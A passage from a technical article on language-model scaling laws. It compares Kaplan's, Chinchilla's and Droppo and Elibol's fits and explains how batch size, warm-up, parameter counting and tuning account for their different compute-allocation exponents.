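| Droppo-Elibol, LSTMs | Reducible (speech) | 0.167 | 64 times |

Kaplan's two values differ because of the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Most of the models used batches of about 524,000 tokens. Early in training, while the loss is high, much smaller batches would do almost as well per update, so large ones waste compute. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute each result would have taken with very small batches. Their correction removes about two thirds of the compute at a loss of 4 nats but only about a sixth at 2.5 nats. The same fall in loss then covers a wider range of compute, which lowers the exponent to 0.050, the value they recommend for prediction.

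*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* tested whether Kaplan's exponent could arise if Chinchilla's law is correct. It used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes, from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, which is roughly Kaplan's range. It left the embeddings out of both N and C and fitted a power law with no floor to the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.066 with Chinchilla's original constants and 0.069 with the corrected ones. That closes most of the gap to Kaplan's 0.057 without any difference in the text or in how the models learned. A pure power law also fitted these artificial curves well over Kaplan's range, which the paper suggests may be why Kaplan and colleagues chose one.

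However, adding a floor does not always produce an exponent like Chinchilla's. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, 2026) fitted a power law plus a constant floor to the losses of models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They repeated the fit with different upper limits on the floor. When the limit forced the floor close to zero, the exponent was 0.048, almost the same as Kaplan's. With the loosest limit, the floor was 1.05 nats and the exponent was 0.074, still less than half of Chinchilla's.

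Ferbach and colleagues conclude that a single power law merges two stages of improvement, a steep one at small scale and a gradual one at large scale. They prefer a formula with two power laws, with exponents of about 0.2 and 0.03, plus a floor. This formula fits the data more closely, but its floor is only 0.11 nats. That is hard to believe as an estimate of the entropy of web text, because a perfect model would then typically give the right token a probability of about 90%. A formula can therefore fit every run in a study without reliably predicting where the loss will level off.

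### What the speech constants mean

In Droppo and Elibol's fit, DC is the amount of data at which the data term equals 1. Its value is 7.35 × 10⁻²³ hours, far less than the hundredth of a second covered by one set of sound measurements. It is so small because a model that always predicts the average sound already has a loss below 1, and because, with an exponent of 0.019, the loss barely changes unless D changes enormously. Neither DC nor NC, which is 10⁻²⁴ of a parameter, has a physical meaning.

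The published constants for Droppo and Elibol's one-variable formulas work only if L∞ is left out. For a model with a million parameters and unlimited data, the power law without L∞ gives a loss of 0.33, the same as the combined formula, and adding L∞ nearly doubles it. Droppo and Elibol also describe the measured losses as linear on logarithmic axes, as a power law without an added constant would be. The exponents of 0.016 and 0.019 are therefore slopes of the total loss, like Kaplan's, even though the printed formulas include L∞.

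Droppo and Elibol's practical advice depends on the same assumption. They calculate that reducing the loss by 5% takes a "14.0-fold" increase in data or a model 24.6 times larger. The figure for data is 0.95^(−1/0.01946), which is correct only for a pure power law. Under the one-variable formula with its floor, a model of unlimited size trained on 1,000 hours would need about 210 times as much data. Under the combined formula, the reduction is impossible, because the predicted loss at 1,000 hours is 0.325, and 5% less is 0.309, below the floor of 0.316.

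Near the floor, the reducible loss falls at a rate set by the inner exponents, about 1.17 for size and 1.43 for data. These are several times larger than Chinchilla's, but the evidence for them is weak. The combined formula predicts that loss falls from only 0.340 to 0.317, or about 7%, between the smallest model on the least data and the largest on the most. The estimates therefore depend heavily on where the floor is. Droppo and Elibol's fit of loss against compute gives a floor of 0.306 instead of 0.316, which would make the best model's reducible loss about ten times larger.

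That fit to compute gave an exponent of 0.197 for transformers, more than ten times the 0.016 for model size. The two exponents measure improvement from different resources, but much of the gap arises because 0.197 describes only the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Chinchilla's exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 also describe the reducible loss, and they are close to 0.197.

The resemblance may still be a coincidence, because exponents depend on how researchers measure error. For example, a learner can estimate a table of probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. Hestness and colleagues calculated that this learner's absolute error, the kind of error in Droppo and Elibol's L1 loss, shrinks as 1/√D, which is an exponent of ½. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the reducible part of its cross-entropy shrinks as 1/D, which is an exponent of 1.

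## What each law says about dividing a compute budget

Scaling laws can answer two questions that people often confuse: how much data a model of a given size needs to avoid being limited by a shortage of data, and how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. The answers differ because the first question ignores how much compute training takes. A researcher with no compute limit can train a model until the loss stops falling, but on a fixed budget, the compute used for the last part of that training would lower the loss more if it went into a larger model.

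### How much data a model needs

Kaplan and colleagues answered the first question with their formula for L(N, D). They measured overfitting as the fraction by which the loss exceeds the loss of the same model with unlimited data. Dividing their formula by its unlimited-data limit gives

overfitting = [1 + (N/Nc)^(αN/αD) × Dc/D]^αD − 1

Overfitting depends on model size N and dataset size D only through the ratio N^(αN/αD)/D, or N^0.74/D, so it stays constant if D grows as N^0.74. Doubling the model size then requires about 1.67 times as much data.

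To find the amount as well as the exponent, they needed a level of overfitting small enough to ignore. They estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, and used that as the threshold. The result is

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a model with a billion parameters, this comes to about 23 billion tokens, roughly all of WebText2. The largest models in the study were slightly too big for that dataset by this standard. Kaplan and colleagues also note that Hestness and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, with data needs growing faster than model size.

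Droppo and Elibol found a slightly steeper rule for speech. The ratio αN/αD is 0.823 in their fit, so each doubling of model size needs 1.77 times as much data. They wanted the contribution of limited data to the loss to be at least ten times smaller than the contribution of limited size, and gave the lower limit as

D > 0.0436 × N^0.823 hours

The coefficient actually gives ten times the amount of data at which the size and data terms in Droppo and Elibol's combined formula are equal. With that much data, the data term is about 1/27 of the size term. A model with a million parameters would need about 3,800 hours of speech, and one with 10 million about 25,000 hours, more than the 23,000 they had.

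Both exponents are below 1, so a larger model needs more data but fewer tokens or hours per parameter.

### How to divide a fixed budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as about C^0.5. Their three estimation methods gave exponents of 0.46 to 0.50 for model size.

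In Kaplan's allocation, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so D grows as N^(0.27/0.73), or about N^0.37. Kaplan also gives a data exponent of 0.74, which describes how fast D must grow with N to avoid overfitting. In Chinchilla's allocation, D grows roughly in proportion to N.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, says Kaplan and colleagues found that compute is best allocated when D grows as N^0.74, but that was their rule for avoiding overfitting. If it were their allocation rule, then with C = 6ND, N would grow as C^0.57, and most of the disagreement with Chinchilla would disappear.

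Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their two rules eventually conflict. If model size grows as C^0.73, the data needed to prevent overfitting grows as C^0.54, but the data used in compute-efficient training grows only as about C^0.26. At a large enough budget, a model would therefore overfit even though it never saw the same token twice. They expected this contradiction to appear at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

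### The general allocation rule

In all three laws, the loss depends on N and D only through a sum of two terms:

Z = A/N^a + B/D^b

The outer exponent and the floor then turn Z into a loss, and a smaller Z always gives a lower loss. We can therefore find the pair of N and D with the lowest loss by minimizing Z, without knowing the outer exponent or the floor.

With compute fixed, D = C/(6N), and Z becomes a function of N alone:

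Z(N) = A N^(−a) + B (6N/C)^b

At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

−aA N^(−a−1) + bB (6/C)^b N^(b−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and rearranging gives a simple condition:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

Each side measures how much a 1% increase in one resource lowers Z. With fixed compute, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. If the left side is larger, moving compute from data to parameters lowers the loss, and if the right side is larger, the reverse does. Solving for N and D gives

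N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (bB/aA)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

The best model size therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of data as C^(a/(a+b)).

Hoffmann and colleagues derived this for their own formula. Videau and colleagues proved that it still holds with an outer exponent, and by the argument above, it also holds with a floor inside the bracket. Videau and colleagues also give a version that doesn't depend on a formula. For any smooth loss, at the best split, a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data.

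The exponent for N has b, the data term's exponent, in its numerator because a large b makes the data term shrink quickly as data is added. A little extra data then keeps that term small, so most of a larger budget can go to the model. The number of tokens per parameter, D/N, changes as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), so it stays constant only if a and b are equal.

The outer exponent can still affect the advice indirectly, because adding one usually changes the values of a and b fitted to the same runs. Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to one large set of language models. The best number of tokens per parameter rose slowly with compute in Chinchilla's formula, as C^0.03, but fell as C^−0.11 in the formula with an outer exponent. Extended to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond the data, Chinchilla's formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the other formula gives between 20 and 40.

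The condition for the best split makes D grow as N^(a/b). Keeping the data term at any fixed fraction of the size term, as in the rules for avoiding a shortage of data, does the same. A single formula for L(N, D) therefore gives the same exponent for the best split and for avoiding a shortage, and only the coefficients differ. Kaplan's exponents, 0.74 for avoiding a shortage and 0.37 for the best split, can't both come from one such formula.

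### Applying the rule to the three laws

The table applies the rule to the published constants. The allocation exponents for Kaplan's formula and for Droppo and Elibol's are our own arithmetic.

| Formula for L(N, D) | a | b | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, rounded constants | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Droppo-Elibol | 1.17 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Kaplan, separate fits | 0.80 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
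| Kaplan, joint fit | 0.74 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Hoffmann and colleagues give an exponent of 0.46 rather than 0.45 for their formula because they used unrounded constants. The larger β in the later replication raises the exponent to just above 0.5. Small differences in the exponent have large effects over many orders of magnitude. For a model with a trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives 94 tokens per parameter, while their estimate directly from training curves, with an exponent of 0.50, gives 21.

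The outer exponent in the Kaplan and Droppo-Elibol laws cancels when the allocation is calculated. Droppo and Elibol's inner exponents are αN/α and αD/α, so the optimal N grows with compute C as C^(αD/(αN + αD)). The same expression works for Kaplan's formula. Droppo and Elibol's estimate of α depends heavily on where the loss floor lies, but an error in α alone would not change the allocation.

All of these exponents are much closer to Chinchilla's 0.5 than to Kaplan's published 0.73, but the Kaplan and Droppo-Elibol rows should not be counted as support for Chinchilla. Both groups fitted these formulas to models trained until the loss stopped improving, or nearly so, and 6ND does not give the compute of such runs. The formulas describe the loss a model can eventually reach on a dataset, not how much training it takes to get there. Kaplan and colleagues warn that following their rule for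 avoiding overfitting does not usually make the most efficient use of compute.

### Where Kaplan's 0.73 comes from

Kaplan and colleagues based their advice about compute on their formula for training time:

L(N, S) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Sc/S)^αS

Training a model with N parameters for S steps with batches of B tokens takes about 6NBS operations. This formula describes models partway through training, on a dataset large enough that overfitting does not matter, so it is suited to deciding how to divide compute.

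Kaplan's law for loss as a function of model size N and training steps S is also additive. If the batch size is fixed, S is proportional to the number of tokens processed, so the general rule applies with a = αN = 0.077 and b = αS = 0.76. The best model size then grows as C^(0.76/0.837), or C^0.91, while the amount of data grows only as C^0.09. The result is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues adjusted S for batch size before fitting the formula.

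Their direct measurement at a fixed batch size was close to this. They fitted a power law to the model sizes with the lowest loss at each level of compute and got an exponent of 0.88. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) copied the batch size and learning-rate schedule of the original experiments and got exponents of 0.864 on one collection of web text and 0.835 on another. The high exponent is therefore repeatable when models are trained and measured in that way.

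The exponent is so high because αS is ten times αN. A modest number of extra steps removes most of the loss due to incomplete training, while the loss due to limited size shrinks very slowly as the model grows. Most additional compute therefore reduces loss more when it is used for a larger model.

The condition for the best split also determines when to stop training. At the optimum, the ratio of the step term to the size term is αN/αS, or about 0.10, so the loss is about 10% above the value the model would reach with unlimited training. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with the more usual practice of training until a model is close to its limit, which they took to mean within 2%. Stopping at about 10% reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. Their answers to the two questions about data differ so much because a model stopped at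 this point needs far less data than one trained until it can improve no further.

### The critical batch size

Kaplan and colleagues got from 0.88 to 0.73 by correcting for the batch size. At each training step, a network's parameters move in the direction that would lower the average loss on the current batch. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. Doubling it makes each step more accurate and roughly halves the number of steps needed, so the total number of tokens hardly changes. Once a batch is large enough to give a good estimate, doubling it saves few steps and nearly doubles the compute. The critical batch size lies between these two cases.

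The exact definition comes from earlier work on large batches by some of the same researchers. Let S_min be the smallest number of steps that can reach a given loss, which requires very large batches. Let E_min be the smallest number of tokens that can reach it, which requires very small ones. For a run that reaches this loss in S steps and E tokens,

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of tokens, E_min, divided by the minimum number of steps, S_min. Training at this batch size takes 2 S_min steps and 2 E_min tokens, a reasonable compromise between time and compute.

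Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on the size of the model:

B_crit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/αB) tokens, with αB ≈ 0.21

The critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. It is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and about 2.5 million at 2.5 nats. Most of the runs in Kaplan et al. used batches of 524,000 tokens, which is twice the critical size at 4 nats and a fifth of it at 2.5 nats. The correction for batch size shrinks small compute budgets more than large ones, which lowers both the allocation exponent and the exponent of loss against compute.

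The formula for L(N, S) predicts the size of this effect. At the best split, the size and step terms stay in a fixed ratio, so the loss falls as N^−αN. Three things then follow for a model that grows along the compute-optimal path:

- The number of steps grows as N^(αN/αS), or N^0.10.
- The critical batch size grows as N^(αN/αB), or N^0.37.
- Compute, which is proportional to N × B × S, grows as N^(1 + 0.37 + 0.10), or N^1.47.

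Solving the last of these for N gives N proportional to C^(1/1.47), or C^0.68. The paper gives 0.71 for this prediction because it uses a slightly different value for an intermediate exponent. Kaplan and colleagues recommend 0.73, which they got by fitting a power law to the corrected measurements. Porian and colleagues repeated the corrected analysis and got 0.717.

The correction also changes how the additional data is used. Data grows as C^0.27, with batch size growing as C^0.24 and the number of steps as only C^0.03. Kaplan and colleagues say the number of steps may not need to grow at all. This allocation appealed to laboratories with many chips, because chips can process different parts of a large batch at the same time, whereas each step has to wait for the one before it.

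The correction depends on extrapolating the critical batch size, and Kaplan and colleagues were not very confident in their formula for it at losses far outside their measured range. The idea of a critical batch size has held up well. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted a large set of runs with a law that has separate terms for model size, training steps and batch size, and found that the law matched earlier measurements of the critical batch size. Chinchilla's formula has no term for batch size, and Hoffmann and colleagues chose their batch sizes by established rules of thumb.

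Even after the correction, 0.73 is far from 0.50, and the rest of the gap comes from how the two groups counted parameters and trained their models.

### Droppo and Elibol's compute frontier

Droppo and Elibol also studied compute, in a separate set of experiments. They trained models of various sizes for 300,000 steps, which was less than one pass through their speech data, and plotted the loss of each against the compute it had used so far. No model at any point did better than a curve of the form

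L(C) = L∞ + (C_C/C)^αC

For transformers, αC was 0.197 and the loss floor, L∞, was 0.306. The curve is a compute-efficient frontier, meaning that a model that touches it has the best size for that amount of compute. A smaller model would need more compute and more data to reach the same loss, and a larger one would need more compute but less data.

Droppo and Elibol could have derived an allocation exponent from these runs, since each point on the frontier belongs to a model of a particular size, but they did not publish one. We cannot work it out from the slope. In an additive law, the reducible loss along the best path falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), so different values of a and b can give the same slope. A slope of −0.197 could come from a = b = 0.394, which divides the budget equally, with N growing as C^0.50, or from a = 0.30 and b = 0.574, with N growing as C^0.66.

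The 0.55 in the table above is therefore only what Droppo and Elibol's formula for fully trained models would imply if C = 6ND applied to it. Even the factor of 6 is uncertain for speech, because D is in hours and the number of operations per hour depends on how many sets of measurements the model processes for each second of audio. This uncertainty affects the coefficients but not the exponents.

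### A hundred times more compute

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now has 100 times as much compute. The table shows what each allocation exponent implies with that model as the starting point.

| Allocation | Growth in N | Growth in D | New model | New data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (0.73) | 29 times | 3.5 times | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 |
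| Droppo-Elibol, formally (0.55) | 12.5 times | 8 times | 12.5 billion | 160 billion | 13 |
| Chinchilla (0.50) | 10 times | 10 times | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |
| Chinchilla's formula, rounded constants (0.45) | 8 times | 12.5 times | 8 billion | 250 billion | 31 |

(The Droppo-Elibol row borrows an exponent from speech and applies it to text for the sake of comparison.)

At a budget of around 10²⁰ operations, Kaplan's fit and Chinchilla's give similar optimal model sizes, roughly a billion parameters each. They diverge as budgets grow beyond that. With Kaplan's exponent, each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the number of tokens per parameter to about an eighth.

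### Testing the advice

Hoffmann and colleagues tested Kaplan's recommendation against their own at a budget of 10²¹ operations. They calculated a best size of 4.68 billion parameters from Kaplan's results and 2.86 billion from their own training curves. They then trained models with 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, using the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. By the 6ND rule, the larger model trained on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller on about 60 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

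This is the fairest comparison in the paper because little else differs between the two models. But the budget is only ten times the level at which the recommendations agree, so the expected difference in loss is small. Chinchilla's published formula predicts about 0.02 nats, no larger than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between random starting points, so one pair of runs at this scale is weak evidence.

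The test with Gopher used nearly 600 times as much compute. Other large models of the time also trained on little text for their size. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 at 1 to 2 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion. They chose the upper end of that range for Chinchilla, partly because text was limited.

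Chinchilla had a higher average than Gopher on MMLU, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and so was more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

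The Chinchilla formula gives a predicted loss of 1.99 nats for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a gap of less than 3%. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in test scores, which is one reason laboratories care about how they divide compute. Some of the improvement may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser or its slightly different tokenizer and mixture of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues had no other pair of large runs to compare.

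The result also can't identify the exponent precisely, because the loss changes slowly near the best split. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Chinchilla's constants give a similar range, from about 0.5 to 2.4 times. Now take Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate that a billion parameters is best at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and extend it to Gopher's budget with different exponents:

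| Allocation exponent | Best size at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 45 billion |
| 0.50 | 69 billion |
| 0.55 | 105 billion |
| 0.73 | 480 billion |

A model with 70 billion parameters would be close to optimal under any of the first three exponents. Chinchilla's success is strong evidence against the far larger models that an exponent of 0.73 implies, but it does not help choose between 0.45 and 0.55.

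### The cost of the wrong split

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated how much compute a laboratory would waste by following Kaplan's advice if Chinchilla's law is correct. For each budget, they put the model size and number of tokens from Kaplan's fit into Chinchilla's formula to get a loss, then worked out how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, Kaplan's split uses 3.7 times as much compute as the best split.

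Their calculation applies Kaplan's fit to the whole budget. However, the fit is in terms of the minimum compute, which a laboratory could achieve only with very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute, so a laboratory that followed Kaplan's advice at that batch size would choose a somewhat smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of 4.68 billion parameters at 10²¹ operations matches the calculation with this adjustment. The table gives figures with and without the adjustment, calculated from the published constants.

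| Training compute (operations) | Cost if Kaplan's fit applies to the whole budget | Cost if training uses the critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 10²² | 3.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 14 times | 7 times |

At the scale of Kaplan's experiments, the two recommendations lead to almost the same loss, so a mistake would have been hard to detect there. The gap in loss grows with the budget because Kaplan's recommended number of tokens grows so slowly. At Gopher's budget, Kaplan's recommended model would have about 490 to 800 billion parameters and would train on only 120 to 200 billion tokens. Nearly all of its reducible loss would come from a lack of data.

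Gundlach and colleagues say they do not know which recipe most developers followed. Gopher's developers did not follow Kaplan's exponents exactly, since their model was smaller and trained on more text than the fit recommends. By Chinchilla's formula, Gopher used about four times the compute needed to reach its loss.

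## Why Kaplan's and Chinchilla's allocations disagreed

Kaplan's exponent for the best model size is 0.73 and Chinchilla's is 0.50, mainly because Kaplan and colleagues studied small models with methods that made the best model for a small budget look smaller than it was. Two groups showed this in 2024, one by training new models and the other mostly by algebra. Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, which was at most partly right.

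### Chinchilla's explanation

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. It usually follows a schedule, because a high rate makes quick progress early in training and a later decay lets the parameters settle. In most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues, the rate rose steadily over the first 3,000 steps, a phase called warm-up, then fell along a cosine curve to zero at 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens.

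Hoffmann and colleagues objected that Kaplan's study used "a fixed number of training tokens and learning rate schedule for all models". To find the loss after 10 billion tokens, for example, one would have to measure it partway through a run planned for 131 billion. The learning rate is still near its peak then, so the loss is higher than in a run whose schedule ends at 10 billion tokens. This makes training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to Kaplan's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

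To support this, Hoffmann et al. trained models with cosine schedules 1 to 5 times as long as the run. The loss was clearly higher when the schedule exceeded the run's length by more than 25%. This doesn't show that a mismatched schedule changes the best split of compute between model size and training data. The split changes only if the mismatch raises the loss more for some model sizes than for others at the same budget.

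Hoffmann and colleagues came closer to the eventual answer when they pointed out that their models were also larger than Kaplan's. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their compute-efficient frontier, the slopes differed, so small models lead to different predictions from large ones.

Kaplan's use of models that had not converged cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with Kaplan that training a large model to its lowest possible loss wastes compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the disagreement to this.

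### Reproducing Kaplan's exponent and then removing it

Porian and colleagues tested the possible causes with more than 900 training runs. They began with Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, and corrected these in turn. Their 16 models had between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and their 12 compute budgets ranged from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly Kaplan's range. For each budget, they plotted loss against model size (an isoFLOP curve) and found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating the best size to compute.

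| Change | Allocation exponent (95% interval) | Range of best tokens per parameter | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's setup) | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 8–1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 9–232 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 7–50 | 292 billion |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 10–39 | 183 billion |
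| Tune the optimiser to model size, without decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 14–16 | 77 billion |

(These results are for one collection of web text. On another, each exponent was within 0.03 of the value shown.)

For the last row, Porian and colleagues went back to a learning rate that does not decay, so the drop in the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497 is due to tuning alone. The final prediction of 77 billion parameters (interval 70 to 86 billion) is close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion. Chinchilla's budget is about 23,000 times the largest budget in these experiments, so using an exponent of 0.571 instead of 0.497 more than doubles the predicted size.

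The starting exponent of 0.835 corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured at a fixed batch size, before they corrected for batch size and got 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and Kaplan's way of counting, they got 0.717. Tuning therefore accounts for roughly the part of the gap that Kaplan's batch-size correction had already removed, and counting and warm-up account for the rest.

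An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fits this account. It also had a long warm-up and left out the last layer, but its researchers tuned the settings of their smaller models. Porian and colleagues note that the study's results roughly agree with an exponent of 0.73.

### Why the errors were largest for small models

At a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so anything that worsens the results of short runs lowers the apparent best model size. In Kaplan's setup this effect was large at small budgets and shrank as budgets grew. The estimated best size was therefore too low at small budgets and nearly right at large ones, which made the line through the estimates too steep. Leaving the last layer out of the compute count also distorted the estimates at small budgets, because it made small models appear to use less compute than they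 did.

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its matrix is the same size as the embedding table, and many models use the same weights for both. Looking up a token's vector takes almost no compute, but calculating 50,000 scores takes a lot. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of N because most models then fell on a single curve, whereas deep and shallow models of the same size had different losses when embeddings were included. But they also left the last layer out of their total for compute, although their list of operations includes the compute it uses.

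The omission is large for small models. The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has 5.2 million parameters outside its embedding table, and all but 0.33 million of them are in the last layer. Kaplan's method counts only about 6% of that model's compute, compared with 92% for the largest model. Small models therefore appeared to need far less compute than they did, which made very long runs look like a good use of compute.

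Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, the best runs ended during the warm-up or soon after it, so a model needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up. As budgets grew beyond that range, the best number of tokens rose only slowly, and most of the extra compute went into model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

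They checked this rule on a model with 108 million parameters, trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Warm-ups from a quarter to eight times the recommended length gave losses within 0.02 nats of one another. A warm-up 16 times the recommended length, slightly longer than Kaplan's, raised the loss by about 0.05 nats.

The fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens caused a similar problem. At the best split, a small model made only a few hundred updates, and a larger one on the same budget made even fewer. Porian and colleagues used 642 of their runs to find good settings for models of different sizes. The best batch size grew roughly as N^(2/3), and the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−1/3). For the smallest model, their rule gives a batch of about 41,000 tokens, one thirteenth of Kaplan's.

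Small batches also needed a higher β₂ to work well. β₂ determines how far back the AdamW optimiser looks when it averages squared gradients to scale its steps. Small batches give noisy gradients, so the average has to cover more steps. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.999 improved the results for small batches. With β₂ fixed at 0.95, the best batch size for small models no longer followed the trend.

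Shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but barely changed it at the largest ones, as one would expect if both problems mostly affected short runs.

The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla recommends, so the chosen settings might favour that ratio. Using data from these runs, Porian and colleagues estimated that ideal tuning for every run length would change the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's. Their rule also sets the batch size from the number of parameters, whereas *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* cites experiments from 2025 in which the critical batch size grew mainly with the number of tokens. These runs cannot show which of the two should determine the batch size, because parameters and tokens grow together when the ratio is fixed at 20.

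### Why learning-rate decay was not essential

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. With tuned models and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.497, so Chinchilla's exponent does not depend on decay.

Kaplan's learning rate schedule was planned for 131 billion tokens, but at budgets like Kaplan's, the best run never used more than 10 billion. By that point the schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so the models being compared had practically no decay. This raised their losses, but apparently by similar amounts for different model sizes, so the minimum of each isoFLOP curve stayed in nearly the same place.

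Decay is still worth using to train a good model. Porian and colleagues found that it lowers the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets. But measuring the exponent takes less compute with a constant learning rate, because one run can supply losses for several budgets. Their experiments with matched decay took about twice as much compute.

Whether this refutes Hoffmann and colleagues depends on what they meant by "learning rate schedule". A schedule includes warm-up, and correcting the warm-up lowered the exponent by 0.10. Porian and colleagues think the hypothesis was only about decay, because the experiment cited to support it varied only the decay and later papers interpreted the hypothesis that way. On the broader reading, Hoffmann and colleagues were right to suspect the schedule but tested only the decay, which mattered less than the warm-up.

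Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* also found that learning-rate decay mattered little, in experiments on models with fewer than 5 million parameters. With the best learning rate for each model and no decay, the exponent was 0.49. It was 0.46 with one cosine schedule per model, the method they attribute to Kaplan, and 0.49 with schedules of six lengths, as in Chinchilla's method. Moving from Kaplan's method to Chinchilla's therefore raised the exponent slightly, but Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall. Using the same learning rate for every model had a larger effect and gave 0.58.

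### Deriving Kaplan's exponent from Chinchilla's law

Pearce and Song's main argument needs no new training runs. They assumed Chinchilla's law is correct and calculated the exponent researchers would find if they left embedding parameters out of the count and studied only small models.

They first related the number of non-embedding parameters, N, to the total, T. A transformer with l layers of width d has about 12ld² non-embedding parameters. If the ratio of width to depth is fixed, l is proportional to d, so N is proportional to d³. The number of embedding parameters is the vocabulary size times d, so it grows as N^(1/3). The total therefore has the form of the conversion introduced earlier:

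T = N + ωN^(1/3), with ω = 47,491

Pearce and Song fitted both ω and the exponent to Chinchilla's models and got an exponent of 0.34, close to the expected ⅓. Embeddings make up half of the total parameter count when N is about 10 million.

The next step is to put T into Chinchilla's formula while measuring compute as Kaplan did, with C = 6ND:

L = E + A/T^α + B/D^β, where D = C/(6N)

Differentiating with respect to N at fixed C and setting the result to zero gives

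s × αA/T^α = βB/D^β

where s = (N + ωN^(1/3)/3) / (N + ωN^(1/3)). Without s, this would be the usual condition for the best split in Chinchilla's law. The factor s is the percentage by which the total rises when N rises by 1%. It is close to ⅓ for a tiny model, where nearly all the parameters are embeddings, and close to 1 for a large one. A low s means that raising N adds little to the model's true size, so the optimum shifts towards more data.

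Solving this condition for D and multiplying by 6N gives the compute for which a model of size N is best. The result is not a power law, but its slope on logarithmic axes gives a local exponent, g, at each model size:

1/g = 1 + (α/β)s − (1/β) × d log s/d log N

For large models, s is 1 and no longer changes, so g = β/(α + β), which is Chinchilla's exponent. For tiny models, s is ⅓ and g = β/(α/3 + β). Between these extremes, s rises with N, so the last term lowers 1/g and pushes g above both limits. The table uses the replication's corrected constants for Chinchilla's law. (The values are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements.)

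| Non-embedding parameters | Share of all parameters in embeddings | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
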